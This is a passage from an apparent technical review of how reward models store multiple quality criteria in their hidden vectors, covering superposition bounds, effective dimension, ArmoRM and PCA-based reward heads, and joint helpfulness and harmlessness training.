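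Elhage and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the training loss into two parts. For the network without a ReLU, with $s_i$ as the storing vector of feature $i$ and $I_i$ as its importance, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1-\|s_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(s_i\cdot s_j)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second rises as they overlap. In a purely linear network, storing an extra feature never lowers the first sum enough to offset the rise in the second. With a ReLU and only one active feature, a negative overlap causes no error because the ReLU sets it to zero. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive overlaps. The ReLU and the bias both work less well when several features are active together, because their interference adds up.

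Correlation between features changes how a network arranges them. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten dimensions on two groups of ten features, where the features in a group were always active together. The network placed the features within each group at nearly right angles, and the two groups overlapped. When there were too few dimensions for this, it placed correlated features side by side. In another experiment, with three pairs of features, each pair collapsed into a single direction once its features were active in about a quarter of inputs or more. The network then kept roughly the sum of the two features and lost their difference. If correctness and clarity merged like this in a reward model, the model could represent how good a response was overall, but not which of the two the response lacked.

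### The width needed when several criteria are active

For longer lists, the important number is $k$, how many criteria are active in the same response. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculated how large $m$ must be for one fixed set of linear heads to read all $K$ criteria with an error below $\epsilon$. Their guarantee covers every combination of $k$ active criteria, with values between −1 and 1.

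Suppose each head equals its criterion's storing vector and no two vectors overlap by more than $\mu$. Each active criterion then adds at most $\mu$ to any other score, so $k$ of them add at most $k\mu$. Keeping the error below $\epsilon$ therefore requires an overlap of about $\epsilon/k$. Among $K$ random directions, the largest overlap is around $\sqrt{\log K/m}$, so the sufficient number of dimensions grows as

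$$m \sim \frac{k^2\log K}{\epsilon^2}$$

Choosing the heads separately from the storing vectors barely helps, because Garg and colleagues also prove that $m$ must grow at least as fast as $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{K}{k}$. If $m$ is too small, any large enough group of criteria contains a pair with crosstalk above $\epsilon/k$. A counting argument then shows that some head receives crosstalk of that size from at least $2k$ other criteria. At least $k$ of these shift that head's score in the same direction, so a response in which those $k$ are active produces an error above $\epsilon$.

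The same growth rate applies to pass-or-fail verdicts, and adding a bias and a ReLU to each head doesn't avoid it. This is consistent with the two-flaw example, where the ReLU did well on average because the bad combination was rare, since Garg and colleagues' guarantee has to hold for rare combinations too.

Sparse decoding needs far fewer dimensions. For each response, it searches for the list of values that reproduces $h$ with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable storing vectors, it exactly recovers every combination of $k$ active criteria if $m$ is around $k\log(K/k)$. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) give an example with a million concepts, 100 active at once. Sparse decoding would need about 920 dimensions and a linear readout about 20,000, while a typical hidden width is 4,096. Both estimates assume that the unknown constants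 in the formulas equal 1. The linear estimate is also outside the range of Garg and colleagues' proof, which for these numbers would require an allowed error above 2.

Linear heads can work with far fewer dimensions if they only have to work for most combinations of features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes one set of $k$ active features and then draws the directions that store the features at random. Crosstalk from different features then has random signs and largely cancels, so its typical size grows with $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$. As a result, a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log K$ is enough.

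The table applies these results to *ARES*, which has a pool of 1,108,163 criteria and a median of 11 per question. The linear rows give the number of random dimensions that is enough, with 99% probability, to keep the error within 0.5 if $h$ has no noise. An error of that size is small enough for a correct yes-or-no verdict. The sparse-decoding row sets the unknown constant to 1, so it shows only the order of magnitude.

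| Readout | Must work for | Growth | 11 active | 30 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse decoding | every combination | $k\log(K/k)$ | 130 | 320 |
| Linear heads | one combination fixed in advance | $k\log K$ | 1,700 | 4,600 |
| Linear heads | every combination | $k^2\log K$ | 31,000 | 230,000 |

A vector with 4,096 usable dimensions would therefore be large enough for a typical rubric of 11 criteria, but too small to guarantee correct readings for every possible rubric of that length. This matters in training because optimizing for high scores may produce the rare combinations that the heads score incorrectly.

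These numbers do not contradict Grivas and colleagues' proof that $2k+1$ dimensions can produce every pattern with at most $k$ passes. The proof applies when the network can put $h$ anywhere, while the results in the table require $h$ to be the sum of the active criteria's storing vectors. Vompa notes that discontinuous encodings can need only about $k$ dimensions, but a slight error in one can change the answer completely. In a sum of storing vectors, small errors in $h$ cause small errors in the scores.

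Features in real networks may be harder to separate than they would be with the random directions that Vompa assumes. Borobia and colleagues computed how many features must be active, in the worst case, before at least one can no longer be read by any thresholded linear score. In all 40 published dictionaries of directions that they tested, this limit was 4 to 40 features lower than in a random set of the same size. The limit also depended on the training loss. In small networks that they trained, it fell to a single active feature with squared error, but reached about 10.5 in the widest networks with fourth-power error, which penalizes large mistakes more.

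Sparse decoding also depends on knowing the storing vectors. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested it on combinations of features that hadn't occurred together in training. Recovery was nearly perfect at every size they tried when they used the true storing vectors, but it failed with vectors that sparse autoencoders had learned from the data, because many of those pointed in the wrong directions. According to Vompa, transformers can in principle do this kind of decoding in their internal layers. A reward head comes after the last layer and computes only a weighted sum, so any such decoding has to happen before $h$.

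### Dense attributes and sparse criteria

Helpfulness, correctness and clarity apply to almost every response, so they don't meet the sparsity condition. If two yes-or-no attributes were each active in 90% of responses, both would be active in 81% of them. Storing them on one line with a ReLU readout would give each an expected squared error of 0.81, compared with 0.09 from always guessing the average.

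Redefining a dense criterion sometimes makes it sparse. If 95% of responses are clear, "is unclear" applies to only 5% of them and carries the same information as "is clear". Ratings like ArmoRM's are harder to convert because they vary from response to response and may have no common value to treat as zero.

Dense attributes can still have their own dimensions, and there is some evidence that language models represent whole-text properties this way. Gurnee and colleagues searched for more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Two-word phrases such as "social security" shared neurons with many unrelated phrases, although adding up the activations of three of those neurons identified "social security" almost perfectly. Whole-text properties, such as being in French or in the programming language Go, each seemed to have a dedicated neuron. Switching off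 the French neuron in the smallest model raised its prediction error on French text by 8% and barely affected its error on other text. Quality attributes also describe whole texts, so they might be represented similarly, but Gurnee and colleagues didn't test any. They also caution that it is extremely hard to prove that a neuron responds to only one thing.

When there aren't enough dimensions, correlation can make up for a lack of sparsity. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to compress lists recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Related words got similar directions, so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". This was clearest when the network had few dimensions or when training penalized large weights. Removing crosstalk with a ReLU requires storing vectors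 of length about 1, so their squared lengths add up to about $K$. Relying on correlations needs a total of only $m$, so a penalty on large weights favors it. This works only while the correlations hold, and it can mislead on unusual inputs such as Vompa's example, "Christmas in July".

Prompt-specific criteria are much closer to the sparse case. A typical *ARES* question uses about one in 100,000 of the criteria in the pool, so two random criteria will hardly ever apply to the same response. Criteria in the same rubric, however, always apply together. Elhage and colleagues' experiment with two groups of ten features suggests making directions perpendicular within a rubric and letting them overlap between rubrics. In the sodium bicarbonate example, the criteria for the dose and the formula would need perpendicular directions, but either could overlap with a criterion about rhyme in a poem.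 Each rubric of 11 criteria would then need only 11 perpendicular directions, which other rubrics could reuse.

The sparse pool matters most for a model that must store information about a response before it knows which criteria will apply. An LLM judge with the criterion in its prompt doesn't have to do this. Many rubrics mix specific criteria with general ones such as "is clearly written". A general criterion applies to almost every response, so if it overlapped with a specific one, it would disturb the specific criterion's score nearly every time that criterion applied. The general criteria should therefore get their own dimensions first.

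### When the policy chooses the data

Sparsity depends on which criteria occur together, and in reinforcement learning the policy's own choices affect that. In *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that this can leave a policy stuck with a poor choice. In their simplest model, a policy chooses between two actions, S and E, and has to report the values of two active features. It has only two dimensions for three features. After S, the active pair is 1 and 3 or 2 and 3, with equal probability. After E, it is 1 and 3 or 1 and 2. The reward is a fixed amount for the action, in this example 0 for S and 0.5 for E, minus the squared errors in the two reports.

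Suppose the policy always chooses S. Features 1 and 2 then never occur together, so the best representation for its data stores them along the same line and feature 3 along a perpendicular one. S earns 0, with no errors. If the policy tried E with this representation, features 1 and 2 would be active together half the time. In those cases, the report of each would include the whole of the other, for an expected penalty of 2, which averages to 1 over all uses of E. E would earn −0.5, so the policy would go back to S. But if it kept choosing E and adapted its representation to the new data, features 2 and 3 would share a line, and E would earn 0.5.

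The researchers prove that this trap is stable. If the policy starts out choosing E less than 38% of the time, it ends up choosing only S. The proof assumes that the representation is always the best possible for the current data and that the policy learns from exact average rewards. Further theorems show that the trap persists even when these assumptions hold only approximately, with small errors in each, and that it can occur even if every feature is equally frequent under both actions. Training the readout separately from the storing vectors reduces the penalty on E, but doesn't remove the trap when $h$ contains some noise and E's advantage is small enough.

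The reward in this model is accurate, and the problem is in the policy's representation. A language model might fall into a similar trap if it wrote short answers because it handled two criteria badly together, and handled them badly because short answers seldom need both. A reward model frozen before training can't adapt to the policy's data, so it couldn't be part of this loop, but one that is repeatedly retrained on the policy's latest responses might be. The experiments used small neural networks on game-like or simulated control tasks, not language models. Agents that started with different preferences developed different patterns of interference, and the action with the higher average return differed between them.

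One remedy is replay, which mixes stored experience into the training data. Shi, Han and colleagues prove that the policy learns the better action if replay keeps enough training weight on that action and the remaining errors are small enough. In their experiments, giving agents access to training states they had neglected reduced interference and raised returns without adding dimensions.

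## How many dimensions reward models use for quality

The bounds on overlap and error all depend on $m$, the number of reward-relevant dimensions. $m$ has to be measured, whereas a model's hidden width can be looked up. Estimates of $m$ range from about two to about a hundred because researchers count different things. Together, they suggest that general quality has a few strong directions and dozens of weaker ones. They give little reason to think that a model like ArmoRM lacks room for 19 criteria, even though several of those criteria clearly share directions.

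### Nineteen heads on 4,096 coordinates

ArmoRM dates from 2024, but it is still a useful case because its heads have names and its weights are public. Wang and colleagues fitted its heads to the frozen network by linear regression, so that $w_i \cdot h$ predicts rating $i$. They then used pairs of responses with a known preference to train the small network that turns the hidden vector at the end of the prompt $x$ into the weights $g_i(x)$. Leaving out the constants and the correction for verbosity, the reward is

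$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,(w_i \cdot h) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,w_i\right) \cdot h$$

For each prompt, the reward therefore depends on a single direction of $h$. This direction is a weighted average of the 19 heads and changes from prompt to prompt.

The hidden width of 4,096 is far above 19, so it doesn't force any two heads to overlap. Strictly speaking, $m$ is probably not below 19, because regression on 19 different sets of ratings will almost never produce a head that is an exact weighted sum of the others. The scores therefore vary in 19 independent directions, but some of these directions may contain little except noise.

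Suppose the accuracy and clarity scores each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and that 5% of each score's variance is independent noise. The sum of the two scores has a variance of 3.8, of which 0.1 is noise. Their difference has a variance of only 0.2, and the same 0.1 of noise makes up half of it. The scores span two directions, but the difference is barely usable. Anyone estimating $m$ has to decide how weak a direction can be and still count.

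ArmoRM's 19 heads also measure fewer than 19 different qualities. Five predict human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity in the HelpSteer dataset. Five more predict GPT-4's ratings of instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and overall quality in the UltraFeedback dataset. Another five concern computer code, one concerns safety, and three predict general scores from other datasets. Wang and colleagues noticed the near-duplicates, such as the two helpfulness ratings, but kept them separate because different judges had produced them under different instructions. Merging the heads whose names plainly mean the same thing would leave about 13.

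The training data isn't enough to calculate the correlations between all 19 ratings, because each response has ratings only from its own dataset. A HelpSteer response, for example, has five of the 19 ratings and usually no UltraFeedback rating to compare them with. A full correlation table would have to use the heads' predictions, which include any overlap that the hidden vector or the fitting introduced. Wang and colleagues note strong correlations with verbosity but don't report a full table.

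ArmoRM's benchmark results show that $h$ contains more than one useful direction. RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The original reward model, with its single head, scored 83.6, and ArmoRM scored 89.0 using the same frozen network. The gains were largest on difficult chat questions (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3), while the score on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. If every useful difference between responses lay along the original head's direction, no choice of new heads and positive weights could have improved the rankings. The overall gain doesn't show how many extra directions ArmoRM uses, and part of it may come from a better main direction.

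### Effective dimension

The effective dimension counts directions without a sharp cutoff, by giving weak directions less weight. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$ are the eigenvalues of the scores' covariance matrix, it is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each eigenvalue is the variance along one of $K$ perpendicular directions. If five eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the effective dimension is 5. If one eigenvalue is much larger than all the others combined, the effective dimension is close to 1. Rescaling every score to a variance of 1 beforehand prevents scores measured on wider scales from dominating the result.

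Take 19 such scores with a correlation of 0.6 between every pair. One eigenvalue is $1 + 18 \times 0.6 = 11.8$, which belongs to the direction in which all the scores rise together. The other eighteen are $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ each. They add up to 19, and their squares add up to $139.24 + 2.88 = 142.12$, so

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{19^2}{142.12} \approx 2.5$$

When every pair of $K$ scores has the same correlation $\rho$, the formula simplifies to $K / (1 + (K-1)\rho^2)$. As $K$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho^2$.

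| Correlation between every pair | Effective dimension of 19 scores | Limit with ever more scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | none |
| 0.2 | 11.0 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

At a correlation of 0.6, a developer could write a thousand criteria and still have an effective dimension below 3.

Using the effective dimension of 2.5 as $m$ in the Welch bound would be a mistake, because the eighteen small eigenvalues add up to 7.2, or 38% of the total variance. A network with only three dimensions would lose 34% of the variance. Keeping 90% of it would take 15 dimensions, and keeping all of it would take 19, the rank of the set of scores.

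This ratio already appeared in the derivation of the Welch bound, which showed that for $K$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, the squared eigenvalues of the Gram matrix add up to at least $K^2/m$. The effective dimension of the vectors is therefore at most $m$. It can be low even when $m$ is large, because the vectors may lie mostly along a few directions.

Noise can also inflate the count. Suppose all 19 scores measured one underlying quality, and independent noise made up 40% of each score's variance. Every pair would again have a correlation of 0.6, and the effective dimension would again be 2.5 rather than 1.

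### Four quality directions in two reward models

Nadaf compared directions for four qualities (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity) in Skywork-Reward, which has a single head, and in ArmoRM. The cosines between pairs of directions ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork-Reward and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM. No pair in either model was close to perpendicular or pointed in opposing directions.

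A model with one head has no separate weights for safety or correctness, so the software has to compute a direction for each quality from examples. It takes pairs of responses in which one is better on that quality, subtracts the worse response's final hidden vector from the better one's, averages the differences, and scales the average to length 1. With a multi-head model like ArmoRM, the software can use the heads' weights directly. Nadaf doesn't specify which method produced the ArmoRM cosines, so the two ranges may not be comparable.

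We can compute an effective dimension, which is at most 4, from the cosines using the Gram matrix of the four directions. Nadaf gives only the smallest and largest cosine for each model, but these limit the effective dimension to between 1.2 and 1.9 for Skywork-Reward and between 1.2 and 2.3 for ArmoRM.

These low values don't mean that the four qualities have to share two dimensions. By the Welch bound, four directions must overlap only if $m$ is below 4, and even in three dimensions the largest cosine could be as small as 0.33 in absolute value. A network that had too few dimensions and minimized interference would also spread the directions out, making some of the cosines negative, but all of the measured cosines are positive.

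A more likely explanation is that the four directions share a common part. Suppose each one is the sum of a general "better response" direction and a part specific to that quality, and all these parts are at right angles. The cosine between two qualities is then the common part's share of the squared length, so a cosine of 0.7 would mean that the common part accounts for 70% of it. The four directions would still be linearly independent, and heads could in principle separate them by using only the specific parts.

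Averaging differences makes such a common part hard to avoid, because a response that is more correct is often also clearer and more complete, and the average includes all of these improvements. Skywork-Reward also learned to separate preferred responses from rejected ones, so its final hidden vector probably moves in the same general direction whenever a response improves.

Nadaf's results for individual concepts show signs of the same problem. He used the same method to find directions for six concepts, including confidence and hedging, and compared each with the reward head. Confident and hedged answers are nearly opposites, so their cosines with the head should have opposite signs, but in Skywork-Reward both were positive, at 0.26 and 0.25. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so chance can't explain these values. The example pairs for both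 concepts may share some other difference, such as length or polish.

Nadaf also added each concept's direction to the hidden vector in varying amounts and recorded the change in reward. In Skywork-Reward, the reward changed linearly with the amount added. This adds little evidence if he added the directions at the final layer, the software's default, because a linear head responds to an added vector in proportion to the vector's cosine with the head. Consistent with this, the slope for all six concepts was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine.

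### Contribution and cause

Nadaf's main negative result concerns where in the network the reward comes from. Each of the 32 layers has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part adds its output to a running hidden vector. Because the head is linear, the reward is the sum of contributions from these 64 components. Nadaf compared each component's contribution with the effect of patching that component. Patching replaces the component's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected response, reruns the rest of the network, and measures how much the reward changes.

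The two rankings of the components did not agree, with an average rank correlation of −0.26 in Skywork-Reward and −0.03 in ArmoRM. On one helpfulness pair in Skywork-Reward, the largest contribution was 5.6 points, from the feed-forward part of the last layer. The largest patching effect was 30.3 points, from the feed-forward part of the first layer. That effect is nearly five times the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses on helpfulness pairs.

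This test used only one pair of responses for each of three qualities, so the exact correlations could easily change with more data. Patching the first layer also disturbs information about the words themselves, which every later layer depends on, so a large effect there isn't surprising. For ArmoRM, the software used the plain average of the 19 heads as the reward direction, although the model actually weights the heads differently depending on the prompt.

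The disagreement limits what anyone can infer about the stages before the final hidden vector. For example, Nadaf listed the ten components that contributed most to each quality. Any two qualities shared nine or ten of them in Skywork-Reward, compared with six to eight in ArmoRM. If contributions don't predict what happens when a component changes, this overlap is poor evidence that Skywork-Reward, the single-head model, uses one mechanism for every quality. The disagreement doesn't undermine a count of directions in the final hidden vector itself, because a head computes its score from that vector by a weighted sum.

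### Useful directions in preference data

Nadaf chose four directions in advance. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead looked for directions in the data without naming any qualities first. For each of 550,000 pairs of responses, they subtracted the rejected response's hidden vector from the preferred one's. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences varied most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction served as a reward head, and they called the result a decomposed reward model.

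PCA always returns as many directions as the vector has coordinates, here 2,048 for Gemma-2B-RM and 4,096 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so the total doesn't show how many help to predict preferences. The first direction was the best overall in both models. On RewardBench, it was slightly more accurate than a head trained on the same data, scoring 73.5% against 73.3% in the smaller model and 86.9% against 86.2% in the larger. Later directions were better on particular qualities. In the smaller model, the tenth direction picked the more humorous response 96% of the time, compared with 69% for the trained head. Among the first 100 directions, most of the strong predictors came before number 40.

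Picking the best of 100 heads can't explain the result for humor. Each quality had somewhat more than 80 test pairs, and the best of 100 heads guessing at random would get about 65% of them right. So the hidden vector contains information about humor that the single trained head doesn't use.

Luo and colleagues also combined 100 directions into one score, using five labeled examples of each quality to set the weights. Compared with the trained head's accuracy, average accuracy on five qualities, including humor, scientific rigor and user-friendliness, rose from 71% to 90% in the smaller model and from 84% to 93% in the larger one. Using more than 100 directions brought little further improvement.

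This result does not establish that $m = 100$. In the smaller model, 100 random directions reached 85% with the same weighting method, nearly three quarters of the gain. A random direction picks up a little of everything in the hidden vector, so a combination of many can approximate a useful head even if none corresponds to a quality. In the larger model, random directions did much worse, and one of the two kinds Luo and colleagues tried scored below the trained head. The best number of directions also depends on how many labeled examples are available. With only three examples, fewer than 100 directions sometimes worked better, probably because the weights were unreliable.

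The weights provide a rough measure of how the qualities are related. In the smaller model, the weights for storytelling correlated at about 0.87 with those for humor and linguistic creativity. The weights for scientific rigor correlated at −0.35 with those for storytelling and at −0.46 with those for ordinary chat. Many other pairs were close to zero. These are correlations between the weights used to combine the directions, not between people's ratings, so they can't go directly into the formula for effective dimension. But they don't fit a picture in which all the qualities rise and fall together, as in the example where every pair has a correlation of 0.6.

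Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with an instruction-following model that had never been trained as a reward model. Combining PCA directions again beat a single trained head, by 83% to 76% on RewardBench and by 80% to 75% on the specific qualities. At least some of the useful directions therefore exist before anyone trains the network to score responses.

### Ways in which people differ

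Research on personalization offers an example with far fewer dimensions. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) assume that each user's reward is a weighted sum of $J$ base reward functions shared by all users. They arrange the preferences in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. If the assumption holds, the table has rank at most $J$ after a suitable transformation, and its few largest components give a starting point for learning the base functions.

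On PRISM, a dataset with about 1,500 users, adding base functions beyond six brought diminishing returns. The components of the preference table also began to level off at about six. Because the original dataset didn't have different users judging the same responses, Shenfeld and colleagues used a language model to simulate the users and fill in the missing judgments. Most of the preferences were therefore synthetic, and the six dimensions may partly reflect how the model simulates differences between people. The study also allowed only 40 answers from each new user, which makes additional base functions harder to fit even if they capture something real.

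More importantly, this method counts differences between people. If everyone gives accuracy twice the weight of safety, the table can show only that weighted combination, which a single base function describes perfectly. A model with separate heads for accuracy and safety would still need two directions. Six is therefore a plausible estimate of how many ways users' tastes vary in this dataset, but it isn't an upper limit on how many qualities a reward model can represent.

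Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, used a similar model in an experiment where they knew the true number of criteria. They defined 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length, the proportion of adverbs, and the proportion of words that also appear in the prompt. Each simulated user either liked or disliked each property. The researchers trained the reward model only on which response each user preferred. The model had to learn its own features, but the researchers could set how many it learned.

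When the users disagreed more, a reward model that treated them all alike became much less accurate. A model with 32 or more learned features, which could set separate weights for a new user from 30 examples, lost almost no accuracy. In principle, 13 perfect features would be enough, because every user's reward is a weighted sum of the same 13 properties. But learned features are imperfect mixtures of those properties, so having more than 13 can help.

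In another comparison, Barreto and colleagues took the reward model that had treated all users alike and refitted only its final layer, using ten examples for each new user. The refitted model did no better than the original, while the model with 32 learned features predicted about 70% of preferences correctly. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing users can't capture how the users differ. This may be too strong, since the final layer has many more than 32 weights and ten examples can't determine them well. But Wang and colleagues, who had tens or hundreds of thousands of ratings for most of ArmoRM's heads, found useful extra directions in a network trained for one overall judgment.

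### Thousands of sparse features

A reward model can also use far more features than its hidden vector has coordinates, provided that few are active at once. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, introduced a design called SARM that works this way. They trained a sparse autoencoder on hidden vectors from the middle layer of a language model, using only the vector at the end of each text. Its dictionary had 16 times as many features as the vector had coordinates, but for each response it kept only the strongest ones and set the others to zero. With a hidden width of 4,096, this means 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active. The reward is a weighted sum of their activations:

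$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its learned weight. Zhang and colleagues trained these weights on ordinary preference pairs, without ratings for separate qualities. They then used a language model to describe the features based on texts that activated them. One feature that raises the reward responds to calculations and programming, and another responds to ethical considerations such as privacy.

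The researchers chose both 65,536 and 192 before training, so neither number is an estimate of $m$. Keeping only the strongest features is also a nonlinear step, like the ReLU in the two-flaw example. If a feature is inactive in a response, changing its weight doesn't change that response's reward. A developer could therefore adjust the penalty for profanity without affecting most answers about chemistry. This design helps much less with qualities that apply to nearly every response, such as clarity.

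### Too little room, or qualities that occur together

A set of quality scores might have a low effective dimension for two main reasons. The model might lack the capacity to represent the qualities separately, in which case an improvement in accuracy would raise the clarity score even when clarity hadn't changed. Or the qualities might occur together in the text, because a writer who gets the facts right usually explains them well too. Overlap between the heads would then cause few errors until the model scored text that was good in one quality and poor in another.

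For broad attributes like ArmoRM's, the second explanation has more support. The hidden vector has over 200 times as many coordinates as there are heads. The cosines Nadaf measured are all positive, as expected from a common component. In the smaller of their two reward models, Luo and colleagues found directions for humor and user-friendliness that predicted preferences far better than the single trained head did, which is hard to reconcile with a vector that has no room for more directions. Some of ArmoRM's heads are also designed to measure nearly the same quality, so their directions should be similar.

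A wide vector can still lack the information needed to tell qualities apart. A network trained only on overall preferences can reach a perfect score by storing one number for each response, so its training doesn't reward it for representing accuracy and clarity separately. Any separate directions that remain come from its earlier training as a language model. The effective $m$ may then be small because of the training data and objective, and a developer could raise it by retraining the whole network on ratings of separate qualities, without widening the vector.

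To distinguish these cases, a developer could collect responses in which accuracy and clarity vary independently, freeze the network, and fit new heads to those responses. If the new scores separated the two qualities, $h$ already contained the information, and the original data had caused the overlap. If the scores still moved together, the limitation would be in $h$, at least for linear heads. Retraining the network at the same width would then show whether the problem was too few dimensions or the way the network had used them.

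None of the reward-model studies discussed here changed the number of criteria while keeping $m$ fixed, which would be the most direct test of crowding. Barreto and colleagues used 13 criteria and varied the number of learned features, and the medical coding experiment by Grivas and colleagues likewise varied the width for a fixed set of codes. A developer could run the direct test by passing the hidden vector through a layer of ten numbers, training the model with 10, 20 and then 40 heads, and measuring the errors each time. For uncorrelated criteria, the formula for the best linear readout predicts that the model would lose none of the variance with 10 heads, 50% with 20 and 75% with 40. If every pair of criteria had a correlation of 0.6, the losses would be 0%, 20% and 30%.

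## What happens when several attributes are trained in one reward model

No one has run a direct test of crowding, so the closest evidence comes from comparing reward models trained for several goals with models trained for one. The goals interfere in some comparisons and help each other in others, depending mainly on whether their labels agree and whether each goal has its own output. None of the studies shows a shortage of dimensions.

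### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one score

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small, single-head reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences with separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained each of six pretrained networks on the helpfulness part, the harmlessness part and both together, using three random seeds for each combination. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs that the models ranked correctly when tested on the same kinds of pairs they were trained on.

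| Network | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2 | 70.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1 | 72.1 | 64.7 |

The mixed model did worse than both specialists in every row. In the SmolLM2 family, the gap between the mixed model and the specialists' average shrank from 6.1 points in the smallest network to 1.0 in the largest. The GPT-2 family showed no such trend, although the results for its largest network varied a lot between seeds.

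This loss can't be due to the final hidden vector $h$ having too few dimensions, because there are only two goals, $h$ has 576 coordinates even in the narrowest of these networks, and a single head uses only one direction. Larger networks may lose less because they are better at working out from the prompt which goal applies. In that case, the limit would be on what a network can compute, not on the number of dimensions in $h$.

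The mixed models also look better on some tests than the table suggests. XSTest contains harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and harmless requests that sound alarming, which it should answer. The harmlessness specialists nearly always scored the refusal higher, so they were right on 99% of the harmful requests and 6% of the harmless ones. The helpfulness specialists usually scored the answer higher and were right on 12% and 91%. The mixed models got 86% and 64%, an average of 75%, compared with about 52% for either specialist. So joint training taught them something about when to refuse that neither part of the data taught alone. They did much worse than the harmlessness specialists on Do Not Answer (31% against 89%), but every request in that test calls for refusal, so a model that always favors refusals will do well on it.

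The same problem affects a measure that Tanwar and Atanasova call behavioral retention, which is the share of test items that the mixed model gets right among those at least one specialist got right. Retention was 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. On tests where the specialists usually choose opposite responses, one of them is right on almost every item, so retention is nearly the same as the mixed model's accuracy. On Do Not Answer, for example, retention was 33% and accuracy was 31%.

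### What the shared neurons show

To look for the source of the conflict, Tanwar and Atanasova measured the average activation of each neuron in the networks' feed-forward layers. They defined helpfulness neurons as the 10% that were most active in the helpfulness specialist on helpfulness data, and identified harmlessness neurons the same way. About half of the neurons in each set were also in the other. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer would share about 30%.

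Setting the shared neurons' activations to zero in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Doing the same to the neurons on only one list never lowered accuracy by more than 1.2 points.

We can infer little about conflict from either result. Both specialists started from the same pretrained network, so a neuron that is highly active regardless of the conversation would probably end up on both lists. The shared group was also about twice as large as either of the others.

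To test for conflict more directly, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model and recorded whether the two changes moved its accuracy in the same direction (+1) or in opposite directions (−1). The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tests, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tests it was −0.04, compared with +0.09. The evidence for conflict comes almost entirely from the harmlessness tests. Most of these tests offer a choice between refusing and answering, and the specialists had learned opposite preferences between the two.

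Tanwar and Atanasova also argue that each goal's neurons suppress the other goal, because switching off the harmlessness neurons in a harmlessness specialist made it better at choosing answers. On XSTest, its accuracy rose from 6% to 33% on requests it should answer and fell from 99% to 71% on requests it should refuse. Both figures moved toward 50%, as they would if switching off the neurons just made the scores noisier.

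Two attributes can use exactly the same neurons without crosstalk. For example, the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ use the same two neurons but are at right angles. So this study shows that it is hard to fit one score to two sets of labels that often disagree, especially in small networks, but it doesn't show that the networks had too few directions to represent the attributes separately.

### Preference and attribute heads that help each other

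Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, got the opposite result with a different design. They put a preference head and several attribute heads on one network and trained the heads and the network together, whereas ArmoRM keeps the network frozen. The preference head learned from pairs of responses, and the attribute heads from ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The pairs and the ratings could come from different datasets.

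Both kinds of head improved when trained together. With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 40,000 preference pairs, joint training raised the preference head's RewardBench score from 68.5 to 77.8 and the average of the attribute heads from 66.0 to 79.9. The gains were smaller with 400,000 pairs and a different set of ratings. The preference head rose from 76.3 to 79.8 and the attribute average from 76.3 to 80.7.

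The jointly trained model had seen more data than either of its competitors, but one experiment largely rules this out as an explanation for its results. Zhang and colleagues made the preference pairs by combining each response's attribute ratings into an overall score, so the pairs contained no new judgments. The attribute heads of a 3-billion-parameter model still improved, from 51.3 to 56.8 with one dataset and from 50.0 to 56.3 with another. But guessing scores about 50 on this benchmark, so the heads remained weak with both datasets.

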